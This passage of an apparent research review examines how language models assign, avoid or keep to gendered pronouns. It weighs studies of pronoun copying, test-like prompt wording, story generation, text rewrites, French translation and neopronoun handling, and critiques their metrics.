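Suppose the supplied pronoun is "she" half the time. A model that always copies it has an M of 1 in both arrangements, and each person gets "she" half the time, so ΔC = |1 − 1| − 0 = 0. Plain copying therefore does not count as irreducible. Now suppose a model copies the pronoun for the mechanic but picks the opposite one for the customer. Each person still gets "she" half the time, but M is 1 in one arrangement and −1 in the other, so ΔC = 2. Describing this model as having a fixed tendency to call mechanics "he" that the context only strengthens or weakens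 would be misleading.

ΔC was above zero for 19% of the 180 template pairs in Qwen, 22% in Llama, 27% in GPT-OSS, 39% in Gemma and 52% in Phi-4. The researchers conclude that, for those pairs, a model's bias is not a stable quantity that context shifts up or down.

The word "irreducible" overstates this result, because ΔC rules out only uniform copying. A model that copied the pronoun in one arrangement and chose at random in the other would have a ΔC of 1. The percentages are also fragile because a pair counted if ΔC was above zero with either order of the options. In GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of pairs met that condition with "he" listed first, but only 3% did with "she" first.

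The formula printed in the paper also has a problem. It calculates M by multiplying the two people's separate leans, which means ΔC can never be above zero, so the percentages presumably come from a version that uses the actual pairs of pronouns. The main result, that an irrelevant pronoun changes the answer, does not depend on this calculation.

### What a test without "they" leaves out

WinoPron's templates work with "they", but Kumar and colleagues excluded it because they wanted answers that differed only in gender, so that they could attribute any change to the added sentence. In semantic terms, "he" presupposes that the mechanic is a man and "she" that the mechanic is a woman, so the two are equally informative. "They" is less informative because it fits any mechanic.

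Leaving out "they" is reasonable for the study's question. But "they" can refer to any mechanic because it adds nothing to what the sentence states, and without it the study cannot measure whether models default to two genders.

A study of images shows how much forcing a model to choose a gender can affect the result. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open models that accept both images and text. They generated images of people at work whose faces and bodies gave no sign of gender, 60 for most of the 15 occupations. They asked each model to describe what the person was doing, and separately asked: "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

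The ranges below run from the lowest of the four models to the highest:

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Called male in a free description | Called male in a forced guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 0–2% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 0% | 88–98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 0–7% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 0–8% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 0–37% | 72–97% |

LLaVA produced nearly all of the gendered descriptions, and the other three models almost never mentioned gender. When required to guess, all four mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women mostly do. One response described flower shops as typically associated with women and a florist's job as not specific to any gender, but still gave "male" as the guess.

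Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the forced guesses as evidence of a bias that the neutral descriptions hide. The guesses do lean strongly towards men, but the models had not treated the figures as men, at least in writing, until the question required an answer. A user will get "a person" from most of these models when asking for a description, but will usually get "male" when their software requires one of two labels.

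### Wording that resembles a test

When "they" is an option, the wording of the question affects how often a model chooses it. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair. They measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", grouping forms such as "him" and "themself" with the matching pronoun.

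They suspected that prompts resembling a bias test would produce different answers, and they varied two features of such prompts: whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction or a direct question. One of their four tasks, word association, used all four combinations:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender not mentioned | The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is | What word immediately comes to mind when you hear long hair? The word is: |
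| Gender mentioned | The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is | What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear long hair? The pronoun is: |

In the other tasks, the models continued a description, chose a word from a list or chose among complete sentences. The last two tasks make no sense without an instruction, so in those the researchers varied only whether gender was mentioned.

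They compared two prompts using the absolute proportion difference, or APD:

APD = ½ × (|change in he| + |change in she| + |change in they|)

Suppose one prompt gives "he", "she" and "they" probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The absolute changes are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the APD is ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. The sum is halved because probability that leaves one pronoun goes to another and would otherwise be counted twice. An APD of 0.3 means that 30% of the probability has moved, in this case from "he" to "they".

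Most of the models averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, though not in Llama 3.1 8B, which was the least sensitive model overall. Wording that resembled a test consistently made models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he", while the change in "she" varied from model to model. When a model began with "they", it later specified the person's gender only 1.5% of the time.

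The APD does not show whether the most likely pronoun changed, so Gao and Kreiss are wrong to interpret an average of 0.5 as meaning that the pronoun choice changes in about half of the cases. In the worked example, an APD of 0.3 was enough to make "they" the most likely pronoun instead of "he". If the probability of "he" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and those of the other two pronouns each rise from 0.05 to 0.25, the APD is larger, at 0.4, but "he" is still the most likely.

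The prompts also differed in ways other than how much they resembled a test. In the list task, the prompt that didn't mention gender offered "He", "The", "That", "Rabbit" and "She", while the prompt that did replaced "She" with "They". Some of the rise in "they" in that task could therefore come from its being on the list. In the association task, one prompt asked for any word and the other asked for a gendered pronoun. The overall result combines the tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

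A smaller, cleaner experiment in the same study shows that a three-word label can greatly change a bias score. The researchers put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question in an existing test that asks models to choose between women and men. The bias score of one version of FLAN-T5 fell from 0.85 to 0.24, and that of a smaller version went from 0.42 to −0.10, which reverses the direction of the bias. The answers also became less varied, so the models may partly have been giving the same answer to most questions. The test did not offer "they" as an option.

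Researchers who ask models about gender directly may see "they" more often than ordinary users would. One explanation is that the training data contained many published bias tests and discussions of how a fair model should answer them. Gao and Kreiss consider this explanation sufficient and do not claim that the models know they are being tested.

### Commercial models with a free choice

Both pronoun studies used open, fairly small models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) tested 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and let them freely continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor". Most of the models used "they" so often that it would have skewed the stereotyping scores, so the researchers excluded it. This is evidence against a strict binary default in this setting, although the study mentions it only to explain the exclusion.

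Because the scores excluded "they", they measured only how evenly a model distributed its other pronouns among "he", "she" and eight neopronouns. To get the top score, a model would have to use "thon" for a doctor as often as "she". The score of a model that wrote "they" 99 times and "he" once would depend only on the single "he".

*Neutrality Bites* (2026), by Imani Finkley, Melanie Walsh and Yuanxi Li, is the most recent test that let commercial models use any pronoun. It asked six models to continue a story in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop, and then arrives. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5, Mistral Medium and Olmo 3.

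Across 23,800 stories, 57% of the characters were neutral or had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female, according to the University of Washington (2026). The models differed widely. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its characters male, compared with 12% for Olmo 3. Claude produced the most female characters, but they were only 4% of its total.

The models called neutral characters "it" or repeated the animal's name, and they used "they" for a single animal in only two stories. In an earlier study, about 1,300 people completed similar stories, and around 3% of their answers used "they". People made 39.8% of the characters male, which is close to the models' average but far below GPT-5.1's percentage.

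Most of the models made characters either male or genderless and almost never female, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a choice between "he" and "she". A test that counted only gendered pronouns would have found an extreme male bias but missed the neutral answers. One that counted only neutral answers would have found that the models mostly avoid assuming gender, but missed the male bias in the remaining answers.

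However, English allows "it" for a bear but not for a doctor, so we can't use the 57% figure to estimate how often the same models would avoid gender for a human character. A test of current commercial models would settle this if it described people in ordinary requests, accepted any pronoun or none, and did not mention gender.

### Whether a model has a stable default

Forcing a model to choose between "he" and "she" can show which it favours and whether a person's job changes that preference. This is useful for predicting what the model will do when software demands one of two labels.

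Token probabilities show how close a model came to writing "they", which a single answer can hide. Sampling many answers can also show this, but the results depend on the sampling settings. Kumar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which in effect squares each probability and rescales the results. A model that assigns 60% to "he" and 40% to one alternative would then produce "he" about 69% of the time. Gao and Kreiss likewise found that changes in wording had larger effects on the words models produced than on the underlying probabilities.

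Pronoun probabilities can also mislead when the model is unlikely to use a pronoun. Suppose a model is about to repeat the person's name and assigns probabilities of 0.02 to "he", 0.01 to "she" and 0.01 to "they". Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 50%, 25% and 25%, which looks like a preference for "he" even though the model was 96% likely to write something else. Researchers measuring a binary default should therefore also report the probability of answers without any pronoun.

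Neither method shows a default that holds for every question. Olmo 3 gave most of its animals no gender and made most of the rest male. But *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that when the 7B version wrote about human workers, in most of the jobs tested it made them women more often than American employment statistics would predict.

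How easily a model's pronouns change may be a more consistent property than which pronoun it favours. Llama 3.1 8B was the least affected by the mention of gender in Gao and Kreiss's experiments and the least affected by the other person's pronoun in Kumar and colleagues'. Two studies are not enough to establish that this is a lasting trait. Gao and Kreiss recommend that researchers use many different prompts and report the range of results, which would make it possible to check whether the pattern holds.

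## Stories, rewrites and translations

People usually ask a chatbot for things like polishing an email, making up a bedtime story or translating a letter, and a model can often avoid gender altogether in these tasks. Short tests that have it fill in a blank with a pronoun, which users seldom request, may be a poor guide to how it handles gender in such tasks. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories by language models, cites 2025 research that found no significant correlation between standard measures of bias and measures taken from longer writing, including bedtime stories.

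### Rewriting a text about someone

Researchers can compare a rewrite with its original to check whether the model added or changed a gender. Kotek and colleagues at Apple designed ProText for this purpose. They paid 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write its 640 texts, one of which is the Leslie note. The researchers assigned each writer a type of noun for the main person and a pronoun to go with it, and the writer picked a noun of that type from a list. The noun had male, female or neutral associations and was a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs." or a kinship term such as "husband". The pronoun was "he", "she", "they" or none. Otherwise the writers chose their own subject and style, and the researchers encouraged slang, sarcasm and emojis. The average text has 66 words.

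In late April 2025, the researchers asked both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier, which produced 2,560 rewrites in total. A language model labelled the results, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. A rewrite passed if it kept the original pronouns, used neutral ones or used none, and failed if it introduced a gendered pronoun or changed someone's gender.

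When the original had "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When the original had "they" or no pronoun, both models often added "he" or "she" following stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she".

One text is about a social worker who came to discuss a ramp and shower rails for a grandmother's house, and it doesn't indicate the social worker's gender. Gemini's humorous version makes the social worker a woman, although the jokes don't depend on it. In that version, the "Accommodation Inspector General" has "graced us with her presence", and "the nice lady" later explains how the family can spend the money.

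In another text, the writer says that Mrs. Thompson has tomorrow's plans sorted and that "they've been on top of everything". GPT-4o's news version changes this to "she has meticulously managed all details" but keeps "they" in a quotation from a colleague. Whether this is misgendering depends on whether "they" is Mrs. Thompson's own pronoun or just the writer's habit, and the text doesn't make clear which.

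Titles and kinship terms had the highest failure rates, but these rates need careful interpretation. The scoring rule counts it as a failure when a model writes "he" about somebody's husband, even though the pronoun adds hardly any new information about gender. Kotek, the lead author, concedes in a blog post that such words may be more strongly tied to a gender than occupations are. The failure rates for names and occupations are lower and more convincing, because the model could rely only on an association.

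In the same post, Kotek writes that models "have become less likely to misgender" but are much more likely to assign gender. The study included no older models, so it cannot establish a change over time. It does show a large gap between inputs with a gendered pronoun, which the models mostly kept, and inputs without one, where they often added one. Kotek's explanation is that developers fixed the cases that existing tests cover, mostly occupations with a stated "he" or "she". This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it from the rewrites alone.

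The evidence also comes from only two models and two requests, and both developers have since released several newer models. Kotek expects that more models and prompts would give the same results, which would be easy to test because the texts are public.

### Couples, narrators and a plural "they"

In 2.2% of the data, the researchers found other problems that the design had not targeted. Several came from assuming that couples consist of a man and a woman. One original begins with Eli Thompson cooking dinner "for the husband". In GPT-4o's version, Eli sets the table "just as her husband arrived home". Eli is usually a man's name, so the assumption about couples apparently outweighed the name. When a narrator complained that Emma had broken up with them, Gemini treated the narrator as a man, calling Emma "his partner". A narrator who was about to marry Kelsey and call her "my wife" became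 "an honest man".

The models also inferred gender from hobbies and errands. A narrator who strayed into a national park while hunting "found himself" in a confrontation with a warden, and another who visited a barber was called "he".

The request for a journalistic style invites this kind of mistake because the model has to replace "I" with a third-person noun or pronoun. But GPT-4o sometimes chose neutral wording when given the same instruction. It described another narrator with a future wife as a "local resident" who "joyfully announced their engagement".

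At least one example on the researchers' list is not an error. They count it as gendering when Gemini changed "Regina's spouse" to "Regina's husband", but the original already used a male pronoun for the spouse, saying Regina is going to be "super happy to see him".

Gemini also turned people referred to by singular "they" into groups. One writer had called a roofer and reported that "they came pretty quickly", and in Gemini's version "these guys" arrived. Another writer had just met Mr. Jackson next door and wrote "They seem fine", and Gemini replaced the neighbor with a family, "the Jacksons". A count of "he" and "she" would miss these changes because the rewrites add no gendered pronoun.

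Neutral wording could also remove a gender that the original had stated. A florist and a hairdresser whom the writers called "he" both became "they". The scoring rule allowed this because the researchers judged that it would rarely matter in their texts. But they saw it happen only when the pronoun went against the stereotype for the job or when the job had no strong stereotype. The examples are few, but if the pattern held generally, a model could seem cautious about gender while making male florists neutral and keeping female florists female.

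### Stories about invented people

If a model writing a story makes an unnamed student a girl, it hasn't made a mistake, because there is no original text or real student to contradict. Bias can appear only across many stories, when a group of people turns up far more or far less often than one would expect.

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. They ran each of 100 prompts 1,000 times on each model. The prompts were "laissez-faire" in that they left every character's identity to the model. A typical one asked for a story of 100 words or less about an American student who excels in history class. Others asked for stories about people at work, friends, siblings and romantic partners.

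The researchers measured who appeared using the half of the prompts in which no character depended on another. Less than 0.5% of characters had nonbinary pronouns in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 3.9% in the school stories. The typical figure was about one character in 600, a tenth of the share in the American population, which the researchers put at 1.7% from a Census Bureau survey.

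The researchers counted a character as nonbinary if the story used a form of "they" or the title "Mx" for that character. This includes characters whose gender the story left open and misses nonbinary characters who use "he", "she" or a neopronoun. The count was tiny even though including characters of unspecified gender would raise it. The study is therefore good evidence that the 2023 models almost never used "they" for a character, but weaker evidence about how often they wrote nonbinary characters.

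The researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract the pronouns because half a million stories were too many to read by hand. At first the model had trouble distinguishing singular from plural "they", as the ProText rewrites did, and it found only 80% of the words that indicated a character's gender. After further training on 150 hand-labelled stories, it found 97%. The small remaining error rate still matters when the group being counted makes up well below 1% of the total.

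The romantic stories were even more uniform, with couples other than a man and a woman appearing in less than 3% of them. Couples of two women appeared at 28% of the rate expected from the researchers' population estimates, and couples of two nonbinary people at 4%. The 4% figure is rough because the researchers based it on splitting the survey's "something else" category for sexual orientation equally among three kinds of couple.

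The stories did not generally default to male characters. Female characters were about 7% more common than in the population, although ChatGPT 4's student characters leaned male. Nearly all the characters were men or women, and the split between the two was nearly even. *We Don't Talk About That*, by Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, found a related pattern in Swedish and English stories, where models often treated dominant identities as the default.

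Newer models may use "they" more. In the pronoun test by Shan and colleagues, most models often wrote "they" when continuing sentences about a friend's job. The kind of text matters too. *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions* had models write 1,692 short descriptions of patients. Only 27 left out the patient's sex, and the rest skewed heavily male overall. Doctors normally record a patient's sex, so a realistic case report would include it, while an email about a new neighbour would not need to.

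### Talking animals

*Neutrality Bites*, the University of Washington study of 23,800 animal stories, gave models much more freedom to avoid gender. Finkley and colleagues chose talking animals partly because they suspected that developers had trained models to be careful about gender when writing about doctors and flight attendants, but not animals. They used seven animals and four settings: a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store.

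The model wrote the 57% of characters without a gender in two ways. In 38.2% of the stories it used a neutral pronoun, almost always "it", and in 19% it used no pronoun and repeated a phrase such as "the pig". The researchers regard the two as nearly equivalent, though they note that "it" is more pointedly genderless and can turn a character into an object. Neither wording makes the animal nonbinary. Of the remaining characters, 9,673 were male and 513 were female.

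The last column of this table, calculated from the study's percentages, leaves out the neutral characters:

| Writer | No gender (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Male share of gendered characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 78 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 97 |
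| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 97 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 75 |

Just over half of the female characters were cats. Each animal appeared in 3,400 stories, and the models wrote only 43 female rabbits, 19 female dogs and eight female bears. The true figures may be lower, because in a check of 200 stories, a fifth of those that the researchers' software had labelled female were mislabelled.

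### How neutral wording can hide a male default

Finkley and colleagues argue that the models' neutral characters obscure how often the rest are male. The models made about the same share of their animals male as people did, and they appear more cautious because they left gender out more often. But among the animals given a gender, 95% of the models' were male, compared with 75% of people's.

The researchers also make a stronger claim, that relying on neutral wording may worsen the bias by removing female characters in particular. Only the river stories can be used to assess this, because people saw no other setting. In those stories, the models made 31.6% of the animals male, about a fifth fewer than people did, and 2.8% female, about four fifths fewer. The study's headline figure, that models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, uses all four settings; for the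 river alone it is about five times. The models most often avoided gender for cats and birds, the animals that people most often made female. They left 89% of cats and 99% of birds without a gender, compared with 53% and 64% for people. These results fit the idea that "it" mostly replaced "she".

However, the comparison with people doesn't show what the models would have written without a tendency towards neutral wording. They might still have written few female animals, since the books they learn from have the same imbalance. Walsh and colleagues at The Pudding, a data journalism site, had earlier examined 300 popular children's books and found that most of the common animals were usually male, except for cats, ducks and birds. The people in the comparison were also The Pudding's readers, and more of those who gave their gender were women than men, which may have raised the number of female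 characters.

The table gives little support to the stronger claim either. If neutral wording displaced female characters, the most neutral models should have the highest male share among the characters who are still gendered. Mistral fits this pattern, with nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. But Olmo 3, the most neutral model, has a male share close to that of people, and the two least neutral models have male shares of 97%. Six models are too few to settle the matter. A better test would measure how often one model uses "she" at different stages of the training that made it more neutral.

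The neutral wording may not be deliberate. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh, the senior author, says it is only a hypothesis that companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias, because outsiders can't inspect most of the models. Readers also disagree about the result. Some participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) welcomed ChatGPT answers that made no assumption about gender, while others found that such answers overlooked the diversity of people's experience.

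### Singular "they" in French

In English, a writer can mention an engineer without indicating a gender. This is much harder in French, because the engineer is either "un ingénieur" or "une ingénieure", and the words around the noun have to agree with it. To translate "this dietitian is known for", a French writer must choose a masculine or feminine form for "this", "dietitian" and "known". Some writers combine the forms with a dot, as in "un.e ingénieur.e", and use the pronoun "iel", a blend of "il" (he) and "elle" (she). These practices are recent and have no agreed standard.

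*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) presents a test built from 806 French sentences about people in 62 occupations. Each sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version, each paired with an English source, for a total of 2,418 pairs. Four open models translated the English into French: Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers examined which French pronoun the models used when translating 246 English sentences with an explicit singular "they". Gemma mostly wrote "ils", the masculine plural, which French uses for groups of men or mixed groups. This turned one person of unstated gender into several people. Even when the researchers asked for inclusive translations, nearly half of Gemma's versions were plural, and the other models often did worse. The researchers acknowledge that some of the English sentences could be read as plural,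 but most could not. They conclude that the models' errors begin in understanding the English, before French grammar is involved. The English rewrite that turned the roofer into "these guys" supports this conclusion.

The models produced almost no inclusive French. The researchers searched the translations of all 806 inclusive sentences for "iel", dotted endings and similar forms. When the prompt only asked for a translation, they found between zero and five sentences with these forms per model. When the prompt also asked for a translation free of gender bias and briefly explained the inclusive forms, the count rose to two for Mistral, 42 for Llama 3.1, 49 for Gemma and 86 for Llama 3.3, or less than 11% of the sentences even for Llama 3.3.

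These counts may understate the models' ability. In the explanation, Jourdan and colleagues told the models to use inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested" and otherwise to write the masculine or feminine, and a sentence containing "they" is not obviously such a request. They added this restriction because the models had made every sentence neutral without it. The models could evidently write inclusive forms, but failed to connect them with a singular "they".

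Of the 806 sentences, 310 contain no clue to gender in English. The same sentence about an engineer at an industrial site appears three times in the data, each time with a different French version as the right answer, so no translator could match all three. "Un ingénieur" is also the traditional choice when the engineer's gender is unknown, because French grammarians have long treated the masculine as neutral. A French reader may or may not picture a man. In the animal stories, researchers could count "it" separately from "he". In French, "un ingénieur" can mean either a man or an engineer of unknown gender, so a translation doesn't show whether the model assumed a man or followed the convention.

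Gemma overwhelmingly used masculine job titles even when the English had "she", which is misgendering under any view of French grammar. Across the four models, translations of sentences about men were closest to the reference translations. The average BLEU scores, which measure overlap in wording from 0 to 100, were 47.2 for men, 44.2 for women and 38.4 for the inclusive sentences. Even when a nearby pronoun made the gender clear, the averages were 47.5 for men and 45.0 for women.

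A translator may also have to choose a gender for someone's partner. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* gives Italian versions of "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner". Google Translate made the girl's partner male and the boy's female, while DeepL used the masculine for both. Only the boy's sentence can distinguish an assumption that couples are a man and a woman from a default to the masculine, since both would make the girl's partner male.

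## Whether models keep to pronouns they have been given

When Gemma gave masculine French job titles to people the English text called "she", it did not have to guess their gender. Tests of whether models keep to a stated pronoun therefore measure a different ability from the tests described so far. A model could write "he" for every mechanic of unknown gender and still use "she" for a mechanic whom the text calls "she".

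An error on such a test can have two main causes. The model may have learned to expect another pronoun from the person's name or job, and this expectation may outweigh what the text states. If so, it should make mistakes even with "he" and "she" when the name suggests the other pronoun. Or the model may have trouble with the word itself, since neopronouns such as "xe" are rare and models often split them into fragments. In that case, it should make mistakes with "xe" whatever the name is.

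### The 2023 test

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, tested whether models use the pronouns stated for a named person. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", describes Aamari as stoic, and leaves a blank where "Xe" belongs. The researchers combined 500 first names, 50 sentences, 11 sets of pronouns (he, she, they and eight neopronouns) and several ways of stating the pronouns to make 3.8 million items.

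The researchers tested 19 models, including GPT-2, T5 and the first LLaMA, all small by today's standards. For each blank, they measured how well each of the 11 pronouns fitted and took the best fit as the model's answer, so a model could not lose points by misunderstanding the instructions or writing something other than a pronoun.

On average, the models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. (A 2025 follow-up quotes the last two figures as 31.0% and 7.6%.) Random choice among 11 pronouns would be right about 9% of the time, so stating a neopronoun at the start of the item barely helped these models. Models differed widely on "they", with the smallest OPT model scoring 21.2% and the largest one tested scoring 94.2%.

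The results for different kinds of names help to separate the two causes. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Stated pronoun | Women's names | Men's names | Unisex names |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 34.7 | 92.1 | 83.3 |
| she | 91.4 | 44.2 | 81.9 |
| they | 27.3 | 28.3 | 38.3 |

The models got "he" wrong about two thirds of the time for people with women's names. Rarity can't explain this, because "he" is one of the most common words in English. The name evidently overrode the stated pronoun. With neopronouns, both rarity and the name seem to have contributed to the errors. Accuracy with neopronouns was very low overall, though the models did best with unisex names, especially ones that are also ordinary words or places, such as Justice and Vegas.

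The models could learn to use neopronouns to some extent. When Hossain and colleagues put 20 solved examples before each item, LLaMA's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%. But its accuracy on "they" fell from 92.5% to 80.7%, so the examples did not simply teach it to follow the stated pronoun.

### Newer models and a score of 21% on "he"

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces MISGENDERED+, an updated version of the test, and reports results for five newer models tested in July 2025. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, first without solved examples and then with them. The last column averages the study's figures for the eight neopronouns.

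| Model | he | she | they | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 / 93.3 | 95.2 / 95.9 | 98.2 / 99.4 | 96.8 / 97.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 / 86.4 | 94.1 / 89.0 | 99.1 / 96.3 | 97.8 / 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 / 80.3 | 86.4 / 85.1 | 94.2 / 98.4 | 73.9 / 94.3 |
| Qwen Turbo | 88.8 / 76.3 | 88.8 / 80.6 | 64.4 / 79.4 | 61.8 / 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 / 77.9 | 15.7 / 83.6 | 24.0 / 99.7 | 30.7 / 89.1 |

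GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet handled almost every pronoun well, including ones that the 2023 models nearly always got wrong. Claude did better on "xe" (100%) than on "he". The solved examples generally helped with neopronouns, but four of the five models got worse at "he". Tang and colleagues overlook this when they write that examples improved every model.

DeepSeek-V3's score of 21% on "he" is hard to attribute to any particular bias. A model that preferred familiar pronouns should do best on "he" and "she", but DeepSeek did worse on both than on the neopronoun "thon", which it got right 70% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that its training included less English, but that doesn't explain why it had trouble with a word as common as "he", or why a few examples raised its score on "they" from 24.0% to 99.7%.

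A failure to follow the answer format fits the results better. Tang and colleagues queried the models through their makers' online services, so the models presumably had to write out an answer that software could recognise, which the 2023 models did not have to do. A model that returned the whole sentence, or "he/him", could lose the point even if it had understood. In another part of the same study, DeepSeek only had to reply with a letter, and it interpreted "he" correctly 96.2% of the time. This explanation is an inference, because the study doesn't break down the wrong answers. It would be wrong if the published data showed DeepSeek writing "she" for people whose stated pronoun was "he".

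Grammar may account for other low scores. Qwen Turbo was right 91.2% of the time when the blank needed a subject form such as "she", but only 34.2% when it needed a form such as "hers". Tang and colleagues asked for the correct grammatical form, so a model that wrote "the photo is her" would presumably get no credit, although it would not have misgendered anyone. In the 2023 test, models chose among pronouns of the same form, so every error was a pronoun from the wrong set, such as "he" for "she".

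These differences make it risky to read the two sets of results as one trend. Gautam cites research by Subramonian and colleagues in which tests based on probabilities and tests based on written answers gave different results on 20% of instances. But problems with format can only lower a score, so GPT-4o's and Claude's results are good evidence that these models can keep to a stated pronoun in a short text, unless the models saw the published 2023 items in training.

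### When the name and the pronoun disagree

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task. They gave the models sentences containing a name and a pronoun, such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often." They then asked which gender identity the person most likely had, "based on the pronouns", and allowed three answers: male, female or nonbinary.

The study used 19,800 items. Each set of 600 combined 20 men's, women's or neutral names with 30 sentences. "He" and "she" each appeared in 1,800 items, and what the study calls neopronouns appeared in the other 16,200. At 1,800 items per set of pronouns, that last group would cover nine sets, one more than the eight neopronouns the study lists, so it probably includes singular "they".

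The percentages of answers that followed the pronoun when the name pointed elsewhere were:

| Model | "He", woman's name | "She", man's name | Neopronoun, man's name | Neopronoun, woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 70.1 | 99.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.7 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8 | 81.9 | 77.6 | 98.3 |
| Qwen Turbo | 75.7 | 63.1 | 65.7 | 97.7 |

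When Claude was given "he" with a woman's name, it answered incorrectly 58.3% of the time. With "he" and a neutral name it answered "male" 99.8% of the time, so the woman's name must account for nearly all of these errors. The study reports only whether answers were correct, so Claude may have answered "female" or may have treated the mismatch as a sign that the person was nonbinary. The error rates therefore give only an upper limit on how often a model followed the name instead of the pronoun. That limit averages about 20% across the five models and the two kinds of conflict between a name and "he" or "she", and for GPT-4o it never exceeds 2%.

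Almost all the errors that DeepSeek and the two Qwen models made with neopronouns involved men's names. Tang and colleagues don't explain why men's names have so much more influence than women's.

More seriously, the scoring counts "nonbinary" as the only right answer for every neopronoun, although people's pronouns don't reliably indicate their gender. Hossain and colleagues had warned against inferring gender from pronouns in the test that Tang and colleagues extended. If the items included singular "they", the scoring is even harder to defend, since a writer may use "they" for someone whose gender is unknown. The question asked for the most likely identity, so "nonbinary" is a reasonable guess for "xe". But a better answer, which the models could not give, would have been that the pronoun doesn't establish the person's gender.

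The task provides some evidence about the binary default. GPT-4o chose "nonbinary" for 99.9% of the neopronoun items, so it reliably used a third category when the question listed one and the pronoun suggested it. This result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would raise that possibility unprompted.

### Continuing a text that uses a neopronoun

In both versions of MISGENDERED, each item explicitly states the person's pronouns, whereas people usually just use a pronoun and expect the reader to pick it up. The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index, by Shan and colleagues, includes a test without such a statement. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Sophia is a writer and vi gained some fame for vis debut novel", and let it continue. GPT-2 continued with "her words resonated with readers", using "her" instead of "vis".

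Claude 4 Sonnet did best, with an average accuracy of 75% across the 11 sets of pronouns, followed by GPT-4o with 73%. Both had scored about 97% in MISGENDERED+. The scores differ partly because a model continuing a sentence can leave out the pronoun, which Shan and colleagues counted against it. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronoun. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that "the auditor" would provide feedback independently, which avoids the neopronoun but doesn't misgender the auditor.

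When models replaced a neopronoun, they mostly used "he" or "she". GPT-2 and Gemma 2 often turned "ae", "co" and "thon" into "he", while "xe" and "ze" tended to become "she". "They" would have been a safer substitute, but only a few models used it much, Gemini 1.5 Flash most of all. The switch to "he" or "she" is some of the more direct evidence for a binary default, because the text had already given the person a pronoun that was neither.

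Names could override even familiar pronouns. Given a prompt about a Sophia "best known for his book", Claude 4 Sonnet continued with "her book". DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, discussed whether "his" was a mistake. It made such comments so often that Shan and colleagues left DeepSeek R1 out of their ranking. Because the prompt did not say that Sophia's pronouns were he/him, the models could reasonably treat "his" as a possible typing error.

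Models seem to have more trouble writing neopronouns than reading them. Shan and colleagues also replaced the names in 100 maths problems with each of the pronouns. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both averaged 92% correct, with little variation between "he" and "xe".

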